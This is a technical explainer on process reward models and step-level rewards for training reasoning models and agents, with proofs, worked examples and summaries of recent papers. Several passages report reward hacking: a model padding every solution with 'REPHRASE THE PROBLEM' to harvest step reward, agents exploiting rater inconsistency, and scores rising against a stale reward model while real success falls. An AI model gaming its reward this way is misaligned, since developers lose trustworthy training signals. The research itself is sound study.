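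They trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. Using prover advantages, the models reached about 26% and 56% accuracy on 500 test problems, six or seven points above training on outcomes alone. They matched the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth and a fifth of the iterations, respectively. The smallest model was the best prover for both, although each model in training surpassed it within a few updates. For the 2-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with the verifier took less than half the computation of outcome training to reach the same accuracy. That comparison leaves out the computation used to build the verifier, which needs about ten times as much training data as an outcome reward model.

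Setlur and colleagues also tried to make the strong prover useful by giving it less credit for longer solutions. A prover that has to repair a mistake should need more steps, so a longer solution might indicate a mistake. This worked worse than using the small prover. Strong provers tend to ignore what the model has written and solve the problem their own way, so they need about the same number of steps wherever they start.

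These results come from problems with checkable answers and responses of at most 512 tokens, much shorter than the solutions current reasoning models write. How strong a prover should be for long tasks remains open, and the answer probably changes as the model improves.

### The models that learned to rephrase the question

When Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its action value, training collapsed. In repeated runs, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 members can form, it restated the question, set up the right formula, and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Three of the four solutions they print are wrong.

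The reward explains why the model restates the question. A prover that solves a problem 90% of the time still does so 90% of the time after the restatement, so the restatement gets a reward of 0.9 if steps are scored by action value and 0 if they are scored by advantage. Rewarding steps with the starting model's own action values led to a similar collapse, with training reward still rising while test accuracy fell.

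If an update used the exact score of every possible step, the two kinds of score would have the same effect, because they differ by the same amount for every step from a given state. But real training samples only a few steps, so a trivial step with a large positive score can become more likely before the model has found a better one. Subtracting the prover's success rate before the step removes that reward.

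*Process reward models* trained in other ways can have a related problem. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that their absolute scores can reward fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. Its method centres the scores of wrong solutions, which removes the systematic bonus and leaves only the differences between those scores, and gives unstable scores less weight. This improved accuracy on several mathematical benchmarks, but the method needs a known answer to tell which solutions are wrong.

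### Why any policy's advantage preserves the goal

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any assumed policy, even the worst possible one, can replace the true reward without changing which policy is best. This holds as long as the agent maximises the sum of the advantages over the whole episode.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma. For a task with *H* steps and no discounting, let *J* be a policy's expected total reward. Each advantage equals, on average, the reward for the step plus the change in V^μ, so

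$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(r_h + V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h)\right)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in the regret formula. The value after the end of the task is zero and the value at the start is *J*(μ), so the sum equals the agent's true expected reward minus *J*(μ), a constant the agent can't influence. The sum therefore preserves the true reward's ranking of all policies, not just which policy is best.

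Action values don't cancel in this way, as Jia and colleagues show with a two-step task. The agent first goes left or right, for no reward. Its second choice earns 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The assumed policy μ goes left, and would take the worse option on either side. Under μ, going left is therefore worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2.

| Path | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
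|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of action values goes right and earns 2/3 instead of 1. Its first step gets credit of 1/2 for a reward that μ would collect later, and its second step then gets credit for the full reward again. With advantages, the second step gets credit only for the part that μ would have missed. The advantages here add up to the true reward because μ itself earns nothing.

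The theorem also allows for errors in the scores. If their mean squared error is ε, the agent loses at most 2*H*√(*C*ε), plus whatever it loses by maximising the sum imperfectly. *C* measures how much more often some policy might take a step than that step appears in the data used to measure the error. With *H* = 10 steps, *C* = 4 and a typical error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.4, and no run can earn more than 1. Real losses may be much smaller, but small errors in individual scores don't guarantee a good policy.

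When people or AI judges rate the steps, their values need to be consistent more than realistic for the cancellation to work: each state must have the same value at the end of one step as at the start of the next. Suppose one rater scores the first step assuming a capable agent will continue, and values the state it ends in at 0.8. Another scores the second step assuming a weak agent, and values that same state at 0.3. The sum of the scores then includes an extra 0.5 that the agent never earns in the task. An agent trained on such scores can gain by seeking out the states where raters disagree most.

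### What changes when each step is optimised alone

The guarantee depends on the sum of the advantages. In Jia and colleagues' task, an agent that always takes the step with the highest advantage goes right, because going right scores 1/2 and going left scores 0. It then takes the better option and earns 2/3. Going left and then choosing well has a higher sum, but the score for going left doesn't reflect this because it is based on μ choosing badly afterwards.

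The agent has still improved on μ, which earned nothing. If the scores are exact, the performance difference lemma guarantees that always choosing the best-rated step does at least as well as μ. This is one round of policy improvement. Choosing steps this way is guaranteed to give the best policy only if the scores are optimal values, meaning the rater assumes the best later choices.

Further rounds can close the gap. If we rate the steps again, assuming the improved agent makes the later choices, going left is worth 1 and going right 2/3, so the agent now goes left. In general, the agent gets the last choice right after the first round, the last two after the second, and so on. With exact values for every state, a task with ten choices needs at most ten rounds. This is backward induction again, and it only works if we update the ratings each time the agent changes.

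*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun and Bagnell, 2018) describes the range between these cases. The agent learns with the help of an oracle that estimates the value of each state. If the oracle's values are optimal, the agent only has to plan one step ahead. The further they are from optimal, the more steps ahead it has to plan. In the two-choice task, an agent using μ's values goes right if it plans one step ahead and left if it plans two.

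When an agent is trained only on separate ratings of each step, as in training by an overseer's approval, the rater must do all the looking ahead. Such a rater can't rely on the theorem that any continuation policy is adequate.

Setlur and colleagues' method falls between these cases. Jia and colleagues describe it as maximising the sum of the prover's advantages. However, the update that Setlur and colleagues derive credits each step for its effect on the outcome and for its own prover advantage, but not for the prover advantages of later steps. They appeal to a 1999 result on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that adding the change in some function of the state to each reward preserves the best policies. But that result also assumes that the agent adds up the extra rewards over later steps.

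In the two-choice task, a large α can favor the worse action. Suppose the agent has learned to take the better option on either side. Going left then has an action value of 1 and going right 2/3. Adding α times μ's advantages gives 1 for going left and 2/3 + α/2 for going right, so going right scores higher if α is above 2/3. Setlur and colleagues used α values of 5 and 3 in reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that their provers' advantages rarely conflicted this badly with the prospects of the models being trained, but the formula allows it. This is a good reason to want a prover whose advantages agree with the model's prospects.

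Adding up all the later advantages would restore the guarantee but remove most of the benefit. The sum differs from the true reward only by a constant, so with exact values it gives the same average update as outcome training. It can make the updates less noisy, but it can't direct the agent towards different steps. A prover changes what the agent explores only because the method gives a step extra credit for the prover's progress, regardless of whether later steps cancel it.

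### A condition for harmless step rewards

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when step rewards preserve the goal. For each history *h* of an episode, let 𝒜\*<sub>step</sub>(*h*) be the actions that allow the highest total of step rewards from there on, and 𝒜\*<sub>out</sub>(*h*) those that allow the best final outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

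$$\mathcal{A}^{*}_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^{*}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

The proof is that if the condition fails somewhere, a policy can choose an action there that is best for the step rewards but not for the outcome. The condition is useful as a test because it depends only on which actions the step scores rank highest. The scores don't have to be accurate, or even rank the inferior actions correctly. Wu and colleagues also give a margin for error. If every inferior action falls short of the best outcome by at least *m*, the condition holds whenever the totals of step rewards differ from the true values by less than *m*/2.

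A reward for immediate progress can easily fail this test. Suppose an agent has to say whether two face-down cards match, and each card it turns over reduces the final reward by 10%. Guessing without turning over a card has an expected reward of 0.5. Turning over one card leaves the chance of a right answer at 50% but lowers the expected reward to 0.45, so the step scores −0.05. Turning over the second card reveals the answer and raises the expected reward to 0.81, so that step scores +0.36. An agent that maximizes only the next score guesses without turning over either card. If later scores count with a weight of γ, turning over the first card is worth −0.05 + 0.36γ, which is positive once γ exceeds about 0.14.

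Wu and colleagues tested the effect of γ in a task where an agent must identify a hidden category and can first call tools that return noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call. The task is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while those trained on the immediate progress of each step behaved most like a rule that chooses the tool with the greatest immediate benefit. The same difference appeared in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that read plain-language descriptions of the tools.

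They then increased γ from 0, where only immediate progress counts, to 1, where the step rewards add up to the final outcome apart from a constant. They chose histories where the two policies disagree and checked the condition on those. The agents' choices switched from the short-sighted rule to the best policy between γ = 0.50 and 0.70, and the last violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95.

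The quality of the scores matters, as does how the agent adds them up. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used each step's score without adding later ones, and only on problems where every sampled solution had failed. Most of the process reward models tested this way left the trained model less accurate than outcome training did, and one left it less accurate than before training. Only the paper's own reward model brought a substantial improvement. Since all of them used single-step scores, the comparison shows that better scores can help in this setting, but not how much summing would have helped.

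The thresholds Wu and colleagues found also depend on how long a step's consequences take to appear. With γ = 0.95, progress 20 steps later counts for 36% of its value, and progress 100 steps later for only 0.6%. In a long coding task, an agent trained with that setting would have almost no reason to write a test that first becomes useful a hundred actions later, unless the rater already included that benefit in the score.

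## Process reward models for agents that act in an environment

A developer can label a step of a mathematical solution by rollout with only the text so far, which a model can continue a thousand times. When the step is a click, a shell command or a message to a customer, the text is only a record of what happened, so the developer also has to restore the files, web pages and other programs to their state just after the step.

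### Returning to the middle of a task

Suppose a coding agent has edited three files and installed a package. If the developer restores the conversation but not the machine, the agent acts as if the package were still installed. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the whole disk and the conversation after every turn. This is enough for its agents, which run one command at a time and may not leave programs running in the background. If programs are left running, the developer must also restore their memory or repeat every earlier action from the start, as *DeltaBox* (2026) explains. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared repeating actions with loading a saved state in MobileGym, a test environment for agents that operate phone apps. Repeating ten steps took 15.7 seconds, while loading a saved state took 2.97 seconds. They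 also warn that the same actions can lead to a different state if pages load at a different speed the second time.

Saved states don't help with actions that reach the outside world. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email as an example of an irreversible action. Developers can run such tasks in a simulator, but the labels then also depend on real customers and websites reacting as the simulated ones do.

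Rollouts take a lot of compute even when states are restorable. If an attempt has 100 actions and the developer wants eight continuations from each, the number used in Math-Shepherd, the continuations add up to about 400 full attempts. A single attempt at a long coding task can take hours. Liu and colleagues reduce the compute by branching only from promising points of failed attempts. The agent's own model reads the failing tests, chooses where to resume and writes the first new turn. This solved more tasks than four independent attempts did, with 32–52% of the tokens. However, the success rate of these branches doesn't measure the value of the state they start from, because the agent wouldn't normally have seen the test results when choosing its next turn.

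The environment can also respond differently to the same action, so an action's value has to average over those responses as well as over the agent's later choices. Labeling each action correct or incorrect doesn't remove the need to predict what happens afterward. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back", and that an agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. How much a wrong click lowers the chance of success depends on whether the particular agent will notice the mistake.

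### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids returning to the middle of a task altogether. The method, AgentPRM, starts with a policy π₀ that has learned from example runs, and then repeats four steps. In round *i*:

1. Run the previous policy π<sub>*i*−1</sub> from the start of many tasks, several times per task, and record the actions and results.
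2. For each action in each state, average the results of all the recorded runs that passed through it.
3. Train a process reward model *Q<sub>i</sub>* to predict these averages.
4. Train the policy to take actions that *Q<sub>i</sub>* scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from π<sub>*i*−1</sub>. The result is π<sub>*i*</sub>.

If *G*(*s*,*a*) is the set of recorded runs that took action *a* in state *s*, the target in step 2 is

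$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over sampled runs. Step 4 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[Q_i(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\right)$$

where *D* is the set of recorded states and the last term measures how far the two policies' probabilities differ. In this step, the policy only proposes actions for recorded states and the reward model ranks them. Nobody carries the actions out, so the method needs the environment only in step 1.

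The average in step 2 often covers a single run. A state includes the whole history of the attempt, so two runs share a state only while all their actions and observations match. Late in a task, most targets therefore reflect the result of just one continuation, and the reward model has to estimate the expected result by learning from many similar steps. Choudhury also trained the reward model on comparisons between actions taken in the same state. This version had far fewer states to learn from, because it had to discard those visited only once, but the two versions performed about equally well.

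The rounds are necessary because *Q<sub>i</sub>* estimates how well π<sub>*i*−1</sub> would finish the task. Once the agent has learned to use a microwave, for example, picking up a mug that needs heating should score higher, but the reward model keeps giving the old score until it is trained on new runs. The penalty in step 4 keeps the policy close to the one whose runs produced the labels.

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent has up to 30 actions to complete a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Both the policy and the reward model started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and each round used 10,000 runs. The table gives success rates on 134 unfamiliar games. The last column shows the results when the policy proposed 16 actions at every turn and the reward model chose one.

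| Policy | Success alone | Success when a reward model picks from 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| π₀, before the first round | 64.9% | 67.9%, with *Q* trained on runs of π₀ |
| π₁ | 73.9% | 84.3%, with *Q* trained on runs of π₀ |
| π₂ | 85.8% | 88.8%, with *Q* trained on runs of π₁ |
| π₃ | 88.1% | 91.0%, with *Q* trained on runs of π₂ |

With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%. These large models from 2024 had no training on the game, so the comparison shows mainly that a small model can gain a lot from practice. No baseline trains the same small model on final results alone, so the benefit of step scores can't be isolated. The third round improved the result by three games, too few to be sure that the round helped.

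The reward model trained on π₀'s runs raised π₀'s success rate by 3 points and π₁'s by more than 10. Although it had not been trained on π₁'s runs, it helped π₁ more, probably because π₁ proposed good actions more often. Choudhury did not test any reward model more than one round old in this way.

Training for too long against a fixed reward model made the agent worse. In one experiment, its success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's scores on held-out data kept rising. Choudhury had limited how far the policy could drift, and he attributes the decline to too few runs in the reward model's training data. He also tried to detect the problem with several reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, but all their scores rose, so the decline was visible only in the agent's actual success rate.

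### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues also call their method AgentPRM, although it is separate from Choudhury's. They want a step's score to reflect its "promise" and its "progress". Promise is the action value under the agent's own policy. Progress is the advantage, which they calculate as the change in promise since the previous step:

$$\text{progress}_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

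This formula equals the advantage only if the environment is deterministic and gives no reward before the end, as they assume. Suppose a shopping agent has a 50% chance of success after sending a search query. The chance rises to 80% if the results page shows the right product and falls to 20% if it doesn't. The page shows it, and the agent's next click leaves the chance at 80%. The formula credits the click with +0.3 for the rise from 50% to 80%, but the click's advantage is 0 because the chance rose when the page happened to show the right product.

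The reward model outputs a single number *M<sub>t</sub>* for each step. Its training combines the two ideas in one loss, where *Q̂<sub>t</sub>* is the target:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

If we write *e<sub>t</sub>* for the error *M<sub>t</sub>* − *Q̂<sub>t</sub>*, the second term is β(*e<sub>t</sub>* − *e<sub>t−1</sub>*)². It penalises errors that change from one step to the next, but not an error that stays the same throughout the run, such as an overestimate of how easy the task is. The term would make no difference to a reward model that matched every target exactly. For an imperfect model, it puts more weight on getting the differences between steps right. Leaving it out made the agents perform worse.

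Xi and colleagues avoid branching by using temporal differences, a standard technique in which later estimates help to correct earlier ones. Their targets depend on a setting λ. If *R* is the final result, *T* the last step and later rewards are not discounted, the target works out as

$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\left[M_t + \lambda M_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t-1}M_{T-1}\right] + \lambda^{T-t}R$$

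With λ = 1, the target is the result of the observed run. With λ = 0.95, the paper's setting, that result makes up 77% of the target for the first of six actions and 38% for the first of twenty. The rest comes from the reward model's estimates for later steps, learned from many runs. The target therefore mixes the observed continuation with an approximation of the expected one. The method requires 16 ordinary runs per task and no return to earlier states.

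The main tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop, BabyAI, in which agents follow instructions in a grid world, and TextCraft, where they craft items from Minecraft. At each turn, a beam search kept the eight best runs and tried eight actions from each. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 90 to 100 tasks per environment:

| Method | WebShop, success | BabyAI, reward | TextCraft, success |
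|---|---|---|---|
| Training on expert runs, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with each run's result as the label for all its steps | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The method in the third row uses the observed continuation without correction. AgentPRM beat it by more than 20 points on WebShop but by less than one point on BabyAI. The two methods also differ in the progress term, so the table doesn't show how much the better targets contributed. Beam search is possible here only because a simulator can run many copies of the same state. Choudhury considers it impractical for agents whose environments respond unpredictably.

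Xi and colleagues also compared their targets with rollouts from every step. The rollouts took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, yet led to lower scores in the same search (70.5 and 88.3). But Xi and colleagues turned the rollouts into hard labels like Math-Shepherd's, which with 16 continuations hardly distinguish a 15% chance of success from a 90% chance. Averaging the 16 results would have used the same number of tokens and preserved the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good rollout estimates can be.

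### Reading scores from a model and its reference

Oh and colleagues propose a score that needs no rollouts and no separate reward model. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(Q^{*}(s,a)/\beta\right)}{Z(s)}$$

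where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of the state is then *V*\*(*s*) = β log *Z*(*s*), and taking logarithms gives

$$A^{*}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

This quantity is called the progress advantage. If training raised the probability of looking up the refund rules from 20% to 60%, that action scores β log 3, or about 1.1β. An action whose probability fell from 40% to 10% scores about −1.4β. An action with a 90% probability both before and after training scores 0, however useful it is. The formula still holds when the environment is partly random, because *Q*\* averages over the environment's possible responses.

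The continuation policy behind these scores is π\*, the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference. If training has reached that optimum, π\* is the trained model itself, so the optimal continuation is also the expected one. Oh and colleagues admit that this assumption is "barely falsifiable" for public models, since the companies rarely publish training details. We can't test it from the formula either, because for any two models that give every action some probability, we can define a reward equal to β times the log ratio, and the trained model is then optimal for that reward. The formula therefore always gives an exact advantage for some goal, but that goal may not be the user's.

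On four sets of agent tasks, the researchers had a model attempt each task eight times and used the scores to pick one attempt. With Gemma 4 (4 billion parameters), the picked attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, against 33.1% for random picks and 45.4% for perfect picks. With Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters), the figures were 62.1%, 54.7% and 67.5%. Picking by score achieved about half of the possible gain over random picks, more than general-purpose reward models or measures of the model's confidence did. On WebShop, it succeeded on 35% of tasks, against 33% for a reproduction of Xi and colleagues' method, a difference of two tasks.

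These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the formula scores single tokens and the researchers chose the best of 25 ways to combine those scores for each setting. With one fixed rule for picking attempts, the method still had the best average rank of the eight compared. With a fixed rule for predicting whether a run had succeeded, it did worse than a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

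In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, where the true reference was available, using the scores to choose one of 128 runs per puzzle gave a successful run for all 64 puzzles. With an earlier model as a substitute reference, this method beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where moves often go wrong by chance, choosing by score fell well short of a perfect pick even with the true reference. We should expect this, since a score for decisions gives no credit for luck.

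Gemma's scores could also predict the success of other models' runs in an airline customer-service test. A successful run got a higher score than a failed one about 75% of the time for Qwen3.5 and 73% of the time for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. This suggests that scores can be useful for an agent other than the one assumed in the scoring, although the test had only 50 tasks and used complete runs. In a similar retail test, the scores of successful and failed runs barely differed until the end, so they would have been little help in judging unfinished runs.

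### When the policy changes and the scores do not

Training can lead an agent into states that are missing from its reward model's data, making the reward model less accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this can affect even models that score only finished replies, and that unlimited data from the original policy may not solve it. Step scores can also become outdated for familiar steps, because a step's correct score changes with how well the agent acts afterward.

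The main evidence that this may matter little comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). Ordinary reward models for chatbots give meaningless scores in the middle of a reply. Nikulkov trained them so that the score at every token predicts the final score, and that prediction depends on which model writes the rest of the reply. In a test on pairs of replies, the halfway scores were reportedly no more sensitive to a change of data than the final scores.

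That result comes from training on one of three datasets of human and AI preferences and testing on another, not from following one policy as it learned. On the Skywork dataset, the accuracy of the halfway scores was 84.6% when the training data came from the same dataset, and 66.5% or 71.4% when it came from the others. The accuracy of the final scores fell from 92.1% to 73.4% or 83.1%. The accuracy of the halfway scores fell by fewer percentage points in five of the six swaps, but it also started closer to 50%, the level of random guessing. As a share of the margin above 50%, it fell more than the accuracy of the final scores in five of the six. Each swap changes the questions, the writers and the preferences together, so the loss from a different continuation can't be measured separately.

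Nikulkov also trained a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a frozen reward model to provide both the final reward and the state-value estimates that the training algorithm needs. An independent reward model scored this chatbot about as highly as a chatbot trained in the usual way, and each training step took 19% less time. The replies were single turns of at most 1,024 tokens, training passed through the data only once, and a penalty kept the policy near its starting point. An AI judge found no significant difference in quality in a further comparison, but that comparison used a version that kept learning its value estimates.

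The algorithm's settings in Nikulkov's experiment are a stronger reason for caution, because they credit each token with the final reward minus the estimated value of the state before that token. An outdated estimate is the same for every possible next token, so it makes training noisier but doesn't change the average direction of the updates. In Choudhury's method, the step scores determine which of two actions the agent learns to prefer, so an outdated score can reverse that preference. The experiment therefore supports keeping an old model as a baseline, but it doesn't test old scores as rewards.

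An outdated score does no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Opening the cabinet that holds the mug is better than walking past it for almost any agent, which may be why a reward model one round old was still so useful in ALFWorld. The ranking is most likely to change for steps such as the risky action in the two-choice task, whose value depends on skills the agent is still learning. A reward model can have high average accuracy and still make errors on these steps.

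Developers can update the scores without repeating all the work. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), this does not require returning to earlier states. In a second method, for when expert runs are available but rewards are not, Choudhury keeps all the old runs and replaces the recorded next action with one sampled from the current policy. After two rounds, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 63.4% for an agent that only imitated the same experts.

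Alternatively, the scores can be based on something that doesn't change. Choudhury mixed the agent's own action values with the advantages of a fixed reference policy that won 65% of its games. The agent reached 82%, and its training was much steadier than without the reference, when success temporarily fell to 32%. The reference policy's scores don't go out of date, though they can still conflict with the agent's own chances of success. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action revealed relevant evidence, completed a required operation or was invalid, so it doesn't have to assume how the agent will continue. This also works before the agent has had any success. In the paper's sample from early training, 96.5% of the runs failed, but 72.2% of the actions in failed runs gave useful information. These checks can't show whether the agent will use the evidence it finds.

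Saved states make it practical to check old scores against the current agent. A developer can take 200 states from recent runs, have the agent finish the task once from each, and compare its success rate with the average score. The standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point shift would usually be visible. To check the ranking as well, the developer has to run the agent several times from each of two competing actions. These extra runs can be limited to steps where the choice depends on what the agent has recently learned.

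## Annotating real agent runs, including errors the agent later repairs

Agents often repair their own mistakes, which makes the mistaken step harder to score. After the run, a rater can see whether the mistake added two actions or ruined the task, but when the agent made it, both outcomes may have been possible. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label agent runs step by step. Five language models attempted 200 tasks, producing 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. The tasks came from four existing tests: HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (mostly web research), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Two experts independently labeled each step +1, 0 or −1.

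### Three labels and a rule for errors

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly moves the task forward. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misreads a tool's output, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing anything. A reasonable step with little or no effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error page, gets a neutral 0. This avoids penalising the agent for trying things out, which it has to do in an unfamiliar environment.

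Errors also affect the labels of later steps. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it gets −1 too, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to a part of the task that the error doesn't affect. The correction itself gets +1. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable hotel room in Lyon:

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
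| 1 | Searches for rooms on the right date | +1 | Useful and correct |
| 2 | Opens a review site that is offline | 0 | Reasonable, but no progress |
| 3 | Chooses an €80 room, overlooking that it is non-refundable | −1 | Error |
| 4 | Correctly confirms that this room is available | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Looks up the customer's loyalty number | +1 | Needed for any booking |
| 6 | Reads the terms, notices the mistake and switches to a refundable room for €95 | +1 | Corrects the error |
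| 7 | Books that room | +1 | Completes the task |

Step 4 would be fine if judged alone. PRM800K's labellers rarely faced this problem because they stopped at the first negative step, but doing so here would have hidden the repair at step 6.

The rule counts a mistake at every step until the agent notices it, whereas an advantage counts it only at the step where the chance of success falls. If that chance fell from 80% to 60% at step 3 and stayed there at step 4, step 3 has an advantage of −0.2 and step 4 an advantage of 0, but the rule penalizes both steps. As a training reward, the rule would encourage an agent to find its mistakes quickly, but also to stop before the penalties add up.

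Stopping early distorts comparisons of agents by their share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the smallest of the five models, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Suppose two agents each take two correct steps and then make the same fatal mistake. If one stops there and the other takes seven more incorrect steps, the first has 67% correct steps and the second 20%, although neither got further with the task. The share of correct steps is therefore a poor measure of an agent's ability unless the runs are similar in length.

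### What the experts could see

The two experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With an observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* of 0.891, this implies a chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* of about 0.53. Chance agreement is high because the labels are uneven. The published shares for each test imply that roughly 63% of all steps got +1, 32% got −1 and 5% got 0.

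The rule for errors makes even the corrected figure hard to interpret. If both experts think an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of a 16-step run and never corrects it, that one shared judgement produces twelve matching labels. If one of them thinks step 5 was fine, they may disagree on all twelve. The 8,509 labels therefore reflect far fewer independent judgements. Agreement on where the first error occurred would be more informative, but Fan and colleagues report it only for AI judges.

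The experts also all saw the same official solutions and labels from three language models. The researchers provided these because people in pilot studies had often disagreed about complicated tasks, and they told the experts to verify each step themselves. The final labels matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues interpret as evidence of independent judgement. But experts could reject nearly a third of a model's labels and still follow it whenever they were unsure, and those are the steps on which they would otherwise disagree with each other.

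A separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier. However, the disagreement rate was 15.9%, compared with 10.9% when annotators could see the models' labels, and anchoring could explain part of the difference. The two rates are also not quite comparable, because the new group's labels were compared with labels that the original experts had settled by discussion. A direct test of anchoring would be to check whether the original labels are closer to the models' labels than the new ones are.

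Seeing the complete run affects what a label means. The AI judges receive a complete run with instructions to avoid hindsight and use only the information available at each step. Under the same instructions, they can give a 0 to a false statement that nothing later relies on. Suppose the agent in Lyon had wrongly noted that the €80 room was refundable, and the customer had then asked for a hotel in Paris. The note could get a 0, but it would get −1 if a booking had followed. Fan and colleagues also observe that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

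The labels thus combine foresight judgements with hindsight judgements, which use the observed continuation. This is reasonable for describing a finished run, but a model trained to output these labels from the prefix has to predict later events that the experts could read.

### Twenty AI judges

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. They measured how many step labels each model got right, and how often it found the first −1 in a run or correctly concluded that there was none. These are six of the results:

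| Judge | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 35.3% | 37.5% |

A judge that called every step correct would get about 63% of the labels right, and eight of the 20 models did worse. The best model came close to the 84.06% that people reached on their sample without the models' labels, and newer models may well have closed the gap. Finding the first error was harder than labeling steps. In the longest quarter of the runs, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the first error and by 4 to 13 points on step labels.

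The two judges examined in detail gave +1 too often, whatever the correct label was. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1, and they also had difficulty distinguishing acceptable exploration from pointless repetition. Neutral steps are rare enough that these mistakes hardly affect the overall score, but the mistakes matter for training. Rewarding every failed search with +1 teaches an agent to search aimlessly, while penalizing each one with −1 teaches it not to search.

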